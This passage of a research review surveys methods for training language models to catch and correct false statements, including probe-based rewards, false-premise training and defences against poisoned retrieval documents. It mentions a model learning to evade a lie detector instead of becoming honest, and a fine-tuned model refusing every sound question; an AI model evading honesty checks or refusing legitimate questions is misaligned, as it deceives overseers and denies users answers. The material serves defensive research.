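For multiplication, Wu and colleagues largely ruled out one possible explanation, that the program inserted the wrong kinds of error. They took 100 solutions with real errors from each model, generated 10,000 synthetic errors for the same step in each solution, and looked for an exact match. Between 95.3% and 99.0% of the real errors appeared at least once among the synthetic ones. They measured this coverage only on multiplication, so a poor match between synthetic and real errors could still partly explain the fall from 94% to 8% on Sudoku.

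One appearance in 10,000 is a low bar, and how closely the program matches a model's real errors may matter. For about 70% of Qwen2.5's real errors, the program had a more than 15% chance of producing exactly that error, compared with about 30% of gemma-3's. Qwen2.5 also kept most of its ability to recognise real errors, while gemma-3 lost most of it. These results are consistent with a closer match helping, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

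A more fundamental difference is where the errors occur. The program inserts errors at random, mostly into steps that the model would have got right, so the model can detect them by redoing the step and getting a different number. A real error occurs in a step that the model got wrong, and redoing it will often give the same wrong number. Even if the two errors are identical, the model will catch only the one in a calculation it can do correctly. The repeated mistakes fit this explanation well.

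Reinforcement learning may make better use of inserted errors, but the evidence is weak. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) started some of a 4-billion-parameter model's training solutions with a flawed step and rewarded the model for reaching the right answer anyway. It then solved 24 of 100 test problems that began with such a step, compared with 19 for a model trained only on clean problems. Both solved 41% of ordinary problems. The difference of five problems could easily be chance, and the flawed steps in the test were synthetic, so the experiment can't show whether the model became better at correcting its own mistakes.

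### From arithmetic to facts

Wu and colleagues trained models that are tiny by current standards, each on a single narrow task. Their percentages should not be applied to a large general model, and Tsui's results show that reasoning models can recover from many errors. But the reason for the failure probably applies to larger models too. Suppose a training program changes a novel's publication date from 1813 to 1831. A model that has learned the correct date can easily detect the change, but it would rarely have written 1831 itself. A model that has learned the wrong date will probably not detect the error.

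A model can check a sum using only its digits, perhaps by another method. Without a search tool, it can check a novel's publication date only by consulting its memory again, which makes factual errors harder to correct than arithmetic errors. They are easier to correct in another respect, because many are guesses and a model's activations often indicate that it is guessing. The model can then withdraw the claim even if it can't supply the right one.

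Inserted errors are therefore likely to be poor practice for correcting misconceptions that a model has firmly learned. They may be more useful for correcting guesses, provided that the training examples also teach the model to withdraw a claim without replacing it. Wu and colleagues' format doesn't teach this, because every admission of a mistake is followed immediately by the right answer. A model that copied this format for facts it didn't know could replace one invented date with another.

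### Rewarding the model for repairing its own claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a model on factual errors that it had made itself. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used Gemma-3-12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model writes an answer. One probe finds the phrases that make a checkable claim, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
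2. When that probability is high enough, the model receives the claim in a separate context and decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it. It also writes the text that carries out its decision.
3. A further probe grades the result. Retractions and corrections have separate probes because they succeed in different ways. A retraction has to identify the doubtful claim and admit uncertainty, whereas a correction has to replace the claim with a true one.
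4. The score for reinforcement learning is the probe's grade multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic. Retractions are easier to learn, so a constraint steers the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which picked out the claims and checked them with web search. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

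In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training a model against an imperfect detector can teach it to evade the detector rather than be more honest. Prasad and colleagues try to prevent this by computing the training rewards from the activations of the frozen base model, which the model in training can't alter.

### Where the 58% comes from

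The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each decision in this test, the model wrote 32 candidate responses. A majority vote settled whether to retract or correct, and the reward probe for that action chose the best candidate of that kind. The reduction has three parts:

| For every 100 hallucinations by the original model | |
|---|---|
| Avoided because the trained model hallucinates less | 10 |
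| Avoided because the model sees earlier corrections in its answer | 35 |
| Resolved by the corrections and retractions themselves | 13 |
| Remaining | 42 |

The largest part comes from an indirect effect. The system inserts each correction or retraction while the model is still writing the answer, and the model then makes fewer false claims in the rest of the text. One reason may be that it becomes more cautious. Answers with inserted corrections contained 59.1 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model. The model may well have left out its more doubtful claims, which would account for some of the 35 points.

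In a separate run, Prasad and colleagues saved the corrections for later viewing instead of inserting them, and the reduction was 31%, more than the 23-point difference between 58 and 35. Without inserted corrections, the model makes more errors as it writes, so there are more to correct.

The original model achieved a reduction similar to that 31% without any reinforcement learning when it used the same probes and inserted its own corrections. About half of the total improvement can therefore come from monitoring alone. Without the probes, the trained model gives only the 10% improvement. It made practically the same number of claims per answer, so this improvement did not come from saying less.

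The direct repairs are the weakest part. The probes detect 56% of the hallucinations that the trained model still writes. Of those, the model corrects 22%, properly retracts 36% and mishandles 42%. Overall, it corrects about one in eight of the remaining hallucinations and retracts one in five. At these rates, the model would resolve about 18 of the 55 hallucinations left after the two indirect effects, but the table shows 13. That figure is net, so the interventions probably introduced some new falsehoods.

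Gemini labeled the training data and also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If it systematically misjudges certain claims, the probes will have learned its mistakes and the evaluation will count them as successes. Prasad and colleagues audited a sample by hand, but it is hard to judge how large this risk is. Obeso and colleagues built a similar search-based grader, which also raised false alarms.

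The experiment also gives a clue about why models fail to correct themselves. When Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma to rate its own candidate repairs from 1 to 10, choosing the highest-rated one helped only slightly. Choosing with the probes, which read the same model's activations, gave a success rate almost 15 points higher with 256 candidates. The activations therefore contain information about which repairs are good, but the model doesn't use it when asked to rate them. This resembles the blind spot, except that here the errors are real and factual.

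### Starting from a failed attempt

As models improve, their errors become harder to collect. If a model attempts a problem several times and every attempt succeeds, none beats the group's average, and the model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on that group. With 16 attempts per group and a 95% success rate, every attempt succeeds in 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or 44%, of groups. At a success rate of 127 in 128, this rises to 88%.

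Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, make errors more common by starting the model partway through a failed attempt. They gave a small reasoning model 128 tries at each of 7,500 mathematics problems and picked out 2,147 that it nearly always solved but had failed at least once. For each of these problems, they cut one failed attempt at nine points, measured how often the model reached the right answer from each cut, and kept the opening, or prefix, with a success rate closest to 50%. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning as usual, except that every attempt began with the prefix chosen for that problem.

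| Training data | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems, from the beginning | 40.7% |
| The same 2,147 problems, from failed prefixes | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

The important comparison is between the third and fourth rows, which use the same problems and differ only in the starting point. Failed prefixes were also about as useful as an equal number of new, harder problems, which are difficult to find for a strong model. The exact cutting point matters little. Cutting every failed attempt in half gave 44.3% without the compute-intensive search for the best point.

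The model also became better at recovering from errors. When Kim and colleagues gave it the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. But it benefited less from being given the first 30% of a correct solution, reaching 65.5% accuracy compared with the original model's 70.3%. Training apparently made it too ready to abandon sound reasoning. In factual writing, the same tendency could lead a model to change true statements, or to silently correct a source text that it should report as written.

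Failed prefixes also become less useful as the model improves, much as a frozen generator's falsehoods do in detector self-play. Accuracy did not rise above 44.5% with further training on the same prefixes. Kim and colleagues then collected new failures from the improved model and reached 45.0%. This is only weak evidence for renewing the prefixes, because the gain is small and comes from comparing the best checkpoints of single runs.

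### Supervised training on real failures

Reinforcement learning may not be necessary if the errors are the model's own. *Reflective Recovery*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), uses ordinary supervised training. The model makes eight attempts at each of 3,000 difficult problems. Chen and colleagues cut each failed attempt off halfway, let the model continue it five times, and keep only the continuations that reach the right answer. They then train the model on these continuations, excluding the original half from the loss, just as Wu and colleagues exclude the inserted error.

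With 6,000 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. Training on the same number of fully correct solutions gave 34.7%, so starting from failures accounts for only 2.8 of the 7.5 points. The method's own results vary by more than that. With data from one round of resampling, the model scored 40.0% after training on 8,000 examples but only 33.3% after training on 10,000. The evidence that starting from failures helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps, because the method beat training on correct solutions on all seven benchmarks, and did so again with a 14-billion-parameter model.

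Chen and colleagues also found that the trained model used more self-correcting phrases. On one set of problems it wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the model trained on correct solutions. This is weak evidence of better self-correction, since the models in the error-injection experiments also learned to acknowledge mistakes that they then repeated.

*Reflective Recovery*, like error-injection fine-tuning, uses supervised training and masks the error, but it gets better results. The obvious difference is that the model itself produces both the errors and the repairs. But the models in *Reflective Recovery* are also several times larger and had already learned to reason at length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of where the errors come from. An experiment that trained one copy of a model on inserted errors and another on an equal number of real errors, then tested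 both on new real errors, would answer the question more directly.

Both ways of using failed attempts require a reliable check of the final answer, which is easy in mathematics but hard for factual claims. They also select starting points from which the model already sometimes succeeds. Training makes that success more frequent, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. If the model never learned when an obscure bridge opened, sampling more continuations will produce more dates, and any correct one will be luck. A version of these methods for factual claims would therefore have to count honestly withdrawing a claim as a successful recovery.

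## Training against false statements in questions and retrieved documents

Some false statements reach a model through a user's question or a retrieved document. Tsui found that models correct a wrong answer in a user's message far more readily than one in their own reply, but in that test the wrong answer was the subject of the conversation. Someone who asks "Why did Jane Austen never finish *Pride and Prejudice*?" assumes that she didn't, and a model can reply fluently without considering whether that is true.

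### Training on false premises

The training data usually pairs each false-premise question with an answer that points out the error and corrects it. It also includes questions with true premises, answered normally, because a model trained only on false-premise questions could learn to object to every question.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, applied this recipe to questions about photographs. They generated the questions automatically:

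1. A model that can read images looks for a fact of a chosen kind in a photograph, such as the number of objects or the meaning of a symbol.
2. It writes a short caption that includes the fact.
3. A language model writes a question that mentions the fact in passing and asks about something else in the caption. For a false-premise question, it first replaces the fact with an incorrect one.

The same models wrote both the sound and the false-premise questions, which should remove most differences in style. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on answers that examine the premise first. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the right format, the right answer, and reasoning that another language model judged coherent.

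| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions judged correctly | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| "False premise" verdicts that were right | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| "Sound" verdicts that were right | 70.9% | 74.9% |

If half the questions had false premises, which fits all three rows, the model caught about 64% of false premises before training and 70% afterwards. It wrongly objected to about 12% of sound questions before training and 11% afterwards, so the modest gain didn't come from objecting more often to all questions. However, Li and colleagues report results on their whole dataset, which also supplied the training questions, and describe no separate test set, so some of the improvement could be memorisation.

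### Choosing the sound questions

The recipe can fail badly if the sound questions are poorly chosen. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, fine-tuned the text model Qwen2.5-7B on false-premise questions from Cancer-Myth, a physician-checked set of questions about cancer. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions, so they took the sound training examples from ARC-DA, a general science question set. They also tried automatically optimising a model's instructions instead of changing its weights, using Gemini 3 Flash.

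| Model | False premises corrected | Sound questions answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 89% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain instructions | 29% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instructions optimised on false premises only | 97% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instructions optimised on both kinds | 50% | 97% |

The fine-tuned model rejected every sound question about cancer. In its training data, every question from Cancer-Myth had a false premise and every question from ARC-DA was sound, so it could tell them apart by topic without checking any facts. When the prompt also contained all the source passages, the model still rejected every sound question but corrected only 8% of false premises, so it had apparently learned to reject questions without learning to identify what was false in them.

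Most real questions contain no false premises, so the fine-tuning does more harm than good overall. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13%. They scored answers from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores by that share, which gave the untrained Qwen model an average of 4.49 and the fine-tuned model 1.43. The fine-tuned model would score higher only if more than about 55% of questions had false premises. Patients may well make false assumptions more often than the average user, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but probably not that often.

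The Gemini results suggest a better mixture. Adding sound questions from Cancer-Myth itself restored nearly all the normal answers but eliminated about half the corrections. Models are still poor at confirming obscure truths. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini to check individual premises from the cancer questions, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. A good training set therefore needs true premises that are as obscure and surprising as the false ones.

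It also needs a policy for false premises that don't affect the answer. In *RefusalBench* (2025), one test question asks for the chief executive of InnoTech, "the Google subsidiary". The expected answer is just the name given in the supplied text, even though the remark about Google is false. Refusing to answer would be unhelpful, but a short correction after the name would do no harm.

Training questions also go out of date. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle the false premises that misled earlier models, so researchers need subtler premises.

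### How often current models object

Without special training, current models tend to make the opposite error from the fine-tuned cancer model. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eleven models as shopping and media assistants in *RPCBench*. Each model received a user's history, some candidate items and a request. In one example, the user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't record type size. An assistant fails here if it recommends a book and invents the type size.

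On 400 pairs of requests, each with a sound version and a flawed one, the models detected 49.45% of the flaws and wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound requests. If 130 of every 1,000 requests were flawed, these rates would give about 64 justified objections and 5 unjustified ones. Such models could object considerably more often without raising too many unjustified objections.

However, many of the flaws are not false statements. On the full set of 4,623 flawed requests, where the average detection rate was 51.5%, the rate varied greatly with the kind of flaw:

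| Flaw in the request | Detected |
|---|---|
| Leaves out something necessary | 10.0% |
| Contradicts itself or the supplied data | 62.9% |
| Depends on information the system lacks | 76.8% |
| Asks for something the system cannot or should not do | 67.2% |

The second row is closest to a false premise in the ordinary sense, so its 63% is a better measure of how well the models detect falsehoods than the overall average. Two old Llama models also lower that average. The other nine detected 58% of all flaws, and none exceeded 60%. All eleven were available by May 2026, and newer models may do better.

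Models sometimes notice a flaw and don't mention it. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses of seven models by reasoning length. The models pointed out the flaw in their final answers most often, 62.9% of the time, when their reasoning was somewhat longer than average. At that length, they identified it in their reasoning 84.1% of the time. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) attributes a similar failure to routine task requests, such as an instruction to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 "in 2019". Training should therefore reward corrections in the answer, since the user may never see the reasoning.

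In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on users' own devices showed the same imbalance more strongly. It invented answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions and refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

### Premises that make a problem solvable

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found a pattern that may explain some of these failures. Madiraju took school word problems and added an invented premise to each. Some premises were useless for the calculation, while others supplied the missing number.

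In one problem, Jones has 14 items and the text gives no price. The model was asked for the total in dollars under two different premises, neither of which the original problem supports. When the question included "given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contains no financial information. When it included "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model calculated 14 × $3 = $42.

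Each figure below comes from 150 questions about a person named in the problem. A response can count in both measures if it describes the question as unanswerable but still gives an answer.

| Model | Called unanswerable: useless premise | Called unanswerable: usable premise | Answered: useless premise | Answered: usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
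| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Models thus seem to check whether they have enough information to answer more reliably than whether that information is supported. This would also explain the 10% detection rate for incomplete recommendation requests. A word problem without a price has no numerical answer, but an assistant can recommend a book even when the request is incomplete.

Calculating $42 may be reasonable, since people often ask what would follow if something were true. Madiraju points out that the models weren't told to reject premises in the question, and the invented premises weren't shown to be false. Two other results are more clearly mistakes. When asked about a passage on the Normans, models sometimes wrote that "the passage states" the invented premise, which is a faithfulness error. And when Madiraju put a wrong number late in Gemma-4-E2B's worked solution, the model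 reached the right answer only 34.5% of the time, compared with 97.9% when the number was missing. It could have caught the wrong number by checking it against the problem.

Madiraju's first remedy was an instruction to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. With this instruction, Gemma-4-E2B's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and its correct rejection of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju did not test why. One likely reason is that the model had to choose a label before doing the reasoning that would reveal a contradiction, and the instruction gave it no better way to compare the premise with the problem. This result comes from one prompt on one small model, so a different instruction or a larger model might do better.

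Training sets should include questions that would be easy to answer if their false premises were true. Questions made by deleting necessary facts only give models practice at noticing missing information, which they already do fairly well.

### Adversarial training with retrieved documents

A false document raises a similar problem, except that the user hasn't asserted its contents. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, developed an early method for it using Llama 2 7B. They prepared four versions of the context for each question:

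- a passage containing the correct answer
- that passage plus one on the same subject that lacks the answer
- that passage plus an irrelevant one
- that passage plus a counterfactual one, in which a wrong name or other entity replaces the correct answer

The model computes its loss on the correct answer for all four versions, and training concentrates on the version with the largest loss:

$$L = L_{max} + 0.1\,(L_{max}-L_{min})^2$$

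If the losses are 0.4 with the correct passage alone, 0.5 with the irrelevant one, 0.9 with the related one and 1.2 with the counterfactual one, then *L* is 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8², or 1.264. The squared term penalizes large differences in loss between the versions. It can also fall if the loss on the easiest version rises, but its small weight limits this effect. The full method adds a second task, in which the model classifies the kind of noise in the context.

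This has the same min-max form as adversarial training for images, but the adversary only picks from four ready-made contexts, so it can't produce more convincing falsehoods as the model improves.

| Training | F1, correct passage only | F1, with a counterfactual passage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passages only | 80.3 | 73.1 | 7.2 |
| All four versions, without selection | 85.5 | 83.3 | 2.2 |
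| Fang and colleagues' method | 87.2 | 86.3 | 0.9 |

F1 here measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. Most of the improvement came from including all four kinds of context. Choosing the hardest version and classifying the noise added about three more points on counterfactual passages. Scores also rose when there was no false passage, so part of the gain comes from better question answering in general.

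Every test by Fang and colleagues included the correct passage, which makes the task easier. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, found that misleading documents greatly reduced the accuracy of answers to health questions, but that models could stay robust when a helpful document was also present. Fang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show how their model would behave if a search returned only the false passage.

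It is also unclear how the model chose between two conflicting passages. It may have used an answer learned in training, or detected that the substituted name didn't fit the rest of the text. Neither method would help much with a carefully written falsehood about something it had never learned.

In later work, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (*All That Glitters is Not Gold*, 2025) use preference training to target distracting documents that are highly relevant to the question, which they consider the hardest kind. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025), however, argues that such elaborate training helps less as models become more powerful.

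### Ranking documents by whether they withstand a biased question

Questions that assume something false often retrieve documents that repeat it, because search tools favour text that resembles the question. Someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours, for example, will tend to get pages that say it does. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate, smaller model to rank the retrieved documents. They call this counterfactual risk minimisation because it aims to reduce the risk of a wrong answer across alternative versions of the question.

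A language model first rewrites each training question in several biased ways, while keeping the correct answer the same. There are three kinds of rewrite:

- a false premise about an entity, such as "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?"
- a mistaken belief about the topic, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?"
- a distraction, such as an added sentence about the eyes of the mantis shrimp

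A teacher model then answers every rewrite with each candidate document. The document's robustness score is the share of correct answers:

$$s_d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[M(\tilde{x}_k,d)=y\big]$$

Here *x̃<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*th of *K* = 5 rewrites, *M* is the teacher and *y* is the correct answer. A document that leads to the right answer for four of the five rewrites scores 0.8. The ranking model learns from groups of eleven documents. Each group has one document with a score above zero, found by searching with the original question, and ten that score zero, found by searching with a biased rewrite.

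The training loss has two parts. The first rewards the model for ranking the good document above the other ten, and the second trains its output to match the robustness score. Liu and colleagues say that the first part also reflects how robust each document is. But when the other ten documents score zero, the first part puts all the weight on the good document whether it scored 0.2 or 1, so only the second part can teach the difference. The scores also depend on what the teacher can answer without a document. If it can already name the painter of the Mona Lisa, even an irrelevant document can get a high score.

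| How the documents were ranked | Ordinary questions | Biased questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ranking model | 46.1% | 40.9% | 5.2 |
| Trained on the biased questions, one document at a time | 54.3% | 48.0% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o as the ranker | 54.5% | 51.0% | 3.5 |
| Counterfactual risk minimisation | 53.9% | 52.6% | 1.3 |

The new method gains 11.7 points over the standard ranking model on biased questions, but a model trained on the same data one document at a time gains 7.1. That simpler model improves just as much on ordinary questions, so it has mostly become better at ranking in general. Comparing good documents directly with misleading ones narrowed the gap between biased and ordinary questions. The new method takes about 0.2 seconds per question, compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

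The system can also use the ranking score to decide when to abstain. Accuracy on biased questions rose from 52.6% to 62.0% when the system declined to answer the lowest-scoring fifth, and to 78.0% when it declined to answer the lowest-scoring half.

The protection depends on which kinds of bias the training data includes. When Liu and colleagues left out examples with mistaken beliefs but kept the training set the same size, accuracy on questions of that kind fell from 53.5% to 45.2%. The test counts an answer as correct if it names Tim Cook without mentioning that Steve Jobs no longer runs Apple, so a user could get the right name and keep the false belief.

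### RAGuard and altered documents

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks that add false passages to the collection a system searches. Its first defence is to train the retriever, the component that finds passages. The retriever turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the question's.

A language model rewrote correct passages in three ways, by adding invented statements, reversing key facts or inserting misleading reasoning. The retriever then learned from triples of a question *q*, a correct passage *d*<sup>+</sup> and a worse passage *d*<sup>−</sup>:

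$$L=\max\big(0,\; s(q,d^-)-s(q,d^+)+0.2\big)$$

where *s* is similarity. If the correct passage scores 0.70 and its altered copy 0.65, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the correct passage leads by 0.2. In 30% of the triples the worse passage was an altered copy, and in the others it was a random clean passage.

An attack succeeds if the altered passage ranks above the correct one and misleads the answering model. Training reduced the success rate from 10.1% to 7.2% when 10% of the data was poisoned, but the rate rose from 6.1% to 9.1% when 5% was poisoned. Neither change means much, because few questions were open to attack. The smallest test had only 33, and the 5% figures match two successes out of 33 before training and three afterwards. The 10% figures would fit seven successes out of 69 before training and five afterwards.

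Kumar and colleagues warn of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the system is later used on. The retriever may have partly memorised which passages suit the training questions, and may be less reliable on new questions and documents. They don't claim that the retriever works beyond the data they tested. A more basic reason for doubt is that a passage's similarity to the question can't establish whether the passage is true. A passage that dates a bridge to 1913 resembles the question "When did the bridge open?" about as closely as one that dates it to 1931. The retriever may instead learn to recognise traces of how the language model rewrites passages.

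RAGuard's second defence needs no training. It removes each retrieved passage in turn, generates the answer again, and discards the passage whose removal most changes the answer or most reduces the model's uncertainty. In tests, no attack succeeded against this filter. But it needs six model calls per question when there are five passages, and it can discard a correct passage that is the only one with the answer. It can also miss two false passages that agree, since removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Provable defences aim to guarantee a correct answer even when a limited number of passages are bad.

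### One question, two documents

In a made-up example, a user asks when the Tarn Bridge opened. The search tool returns document A, which correctly gives 1931, and document B, which gives 1913. The best answer depends on what the model knows and what the user wants.

| Situation | Desired answer |
|---|---|
| The model knows the date | "It opened in 1931. Document B gives 1913, which is wrong." |
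| The model doesn't know the date | "Document A gives 1931 and document B gives 1913. I can't tell from these which is right." |
| The user asks only what document B says | "Document B says that the bridge opened in 1913." |

In the third case, a model that has learned the correct date can add that the document's date is wrong, as long as it keeps this remark separate from its report of what the document says. If it reports that document B gives the date as 1931, it has altered its source without telling the reader, which is a faithfulness error.

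Fang and colleagues' method would train the model to answer "1931" to the original question whether or not it knew the date. If it doesn't know and nothing in the documents shows which date is right, this teaches it to guess. To choose between the first two answers, researchers could ask the model the question several times without any documents. If it consistently says 1931, they can use the first answer as the training target, and otherwise the second. The training target for the same two documents can therefore differ between models, so researchers would have to repeat the check when the model changes.

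The check works for a bridge's opening date but not for facts that change, such as interest rates, because a model may consistently give an outdated figure. Training examples about such facts should include the documents' dates and teach the model to prefer a recent, reliable document to its own memory.

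## Testing whether the skill transfers beyond the training examples

Every training method so far uses a limited set of false statements, but a deployed model will encounter others, from different sources and with different kinds of mistakes. The usual test, on a random fifth of the data held out from training, can't show whether the model will handle these. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), which examines fake-news and sarcasm detection, explains why. If false items happen to be longer than true ones, they are longer in both the training and test data, so a model that has only learned to measure length will pass the test.

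### Five kinds of new test data

| New in the test | Example | What a drop in score may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Train on fakes written by Claude, test on fakes written by Llama | The detector learned one model's style |
| Error type | Train on wrong names and numbers, test on overstated certainty | It learned a few familiar faults instead of comparing claims with the source |
| Task | Train on answers to questions, test on summaries | It relied on the format or length of the text |
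| Subject area | Train on films, test on medicine | It relied on the vocabulary of the subject or on facts it already knew |
| Real errors | Train on synthetic errors, test on errors that models made unprompted | The synthetic errors were too easy or of the wrong kind |

A test that changes several things at once can't show which of them caused a drop in performance. *CrossHallu* (2026) tests the effects of language and dataset separately for detectors that read a model's activations. One experiment trains a detector on English questions and tests it on an Arabic translation of the same questions. Another keeps the language and changes the dataset, and the hardest experiment changes both. Each experiment also runs in the opposite direction, because a detector may transfer well from one dataset to another but not back.

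A drop can also mean that the new errors are harder for any detector. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), general-purpose models had to mark the false words in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 score of 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. Neither model is a detector trained on inserted errors, so the gap reflects the difficulty of the real errors rather than a failure of transfer. The models ranked in much the same order on both kinds of error. Inserted errors can therefore be useful for comparing models even when scores on them greatly overstate how many real errors a model will find.

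### Transfer between synthetic errors

The most favourable evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who changed the generator, the error pattern and the set of conversations one at a time. They had six language models write fakes for each of three sets of conversations, and trained a separate small detector on each batch.

| New in the test | F1 on familiar fakes | F1 on new fakes | F1 for flagging everything |
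|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Set of conversations | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Error pattern | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The last column assumes that the test sets keep the full datasets' three-to-one mix of fakes and good responses, or one-to-one when the test covers a single pattern. If so, the average detector does slightly worse on fakes from a new generator than one that flags everything. This is mainly a weakness of F1 and doesn't prove that the detectors learned nothing. Single-pattern scores are easier to interpret. On a new set of conversations, they ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, well above the 0.67 that flagging everything would score, so some of the skill carried over. Xie and colleagues call this a change of task, but all three sets consist of chats with an assistant, so the change is smaller than moving from answers to summaries.

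The average for new error patterns hides how poorly the detectors did on entity errors in one set of conversations, where their F1 was 0.45. If they raised few false alarms, they caught only about three in ten of these errors. In the other two sets, leaving entity errors out of training lowered F1 on them to 0.72 and 0.75. Leaving out nonsensical or irrelevant replies made little difference, probably because the two patterns are so alike that training on one also teaches detectors to catch the other. A left-out error type is a fair test only if nothing similar remains in the training data. The poor result on entity errors is also the most relevant one here, since nonsensical or irrelevant replies need not contain a false statement.

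Some generators' fakes were much better training material than others. Detectors trained on fakes by Llama-2-13B scored 0.98 on that model's fakes in two sets of conversations, but only about 0.66 on those of the other five models. Detectors trained on fakes by Claude 3 Sonnet scored between 0.83 and 0.92 on that model's fakes and between 0.90 and 0.96 on other models' fakes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the unfamiliar fakes were different for each detector, and Claude's were among the hardest. Still, a nearly perfect score on familiar fakes doesn't guarantee transfer, and may mean that those fakes contain an easy cue.

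Mixing fakes from several generators, without increasing the total number, raised F1 on new generators from 0.85 to 0.88 and lowered it on familiar ones from 0.94 to 0.91. It also raised the worst score on left-out entity errors from 0.45 to 0.76. It is less clear whether the style guidelines help. Detectors trained without them did slightly better on new generators, at 0.87. For new conversations, Xie and colleagues report 0.82 without the guidelines and 0.87 with them in their summary, but their detailed scores without the guidelines average 0.89.

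In another experiment, a language model chose the error patterns. Detectors trained on one set of conversations scored 0.67 on every pattern in the other two sets, which is exactly what they would score by flagging everything. Without that baseline, a reader could easily mistake this complete failure for a moderate drop. Detectors trained on another set scored between 0.92 and 0.98.

All the fakes in these tests were synthetic, so the results can't show how well the detectors would find real hallucinations.

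### How a detector can score well on RAGTruth without finding hallucinations

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tested several detectors that read a model's activations. They included SAPLMA, a simple probe, and ReDeEP, which estimates how much the model draws on the supplied source and how much on what it learned in training.

ReDeEP has an AUC of 0.73 on RAGTruth's responses from Llama-2-7B, but its AUC is lower within each task. It is 0.64 for answers, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The overall AUC can exceed all three because it also compares responses from different tasks. Llama-2-7B hallucinates most often in business descriptions, so a detector can raise its overall AUC by giving every business description a high score, whatever the text contains.

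To show how much this is worth, the researchers tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Their figures imply these counts for the test set:

| Task | Responses | Containing a hallucination | Flagged by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 150 | 123 | 150 |
| Answers | 150 | 52 | 0 |
| Summaries | 150 | 51 | 0 |

The rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 faithful ones (12%). The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2, which gives 0.71. That nearly matches ReDeEP's AUC and is slightly higher than SAPLMA's 0.70. A detector could easily learn the rule from activations, because only the prompts for business descriptions contain JSON-formatted data, and a linear probe recognised those prompts perfectly.

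The flaw is in the evaluation, not the dataset. The dataset's creators reported each task separately, and the flaw arose when later researchers combined the tasks into one score.

The Samsung researchers then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Detector | AUC on RAGTruth | AUC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
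| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
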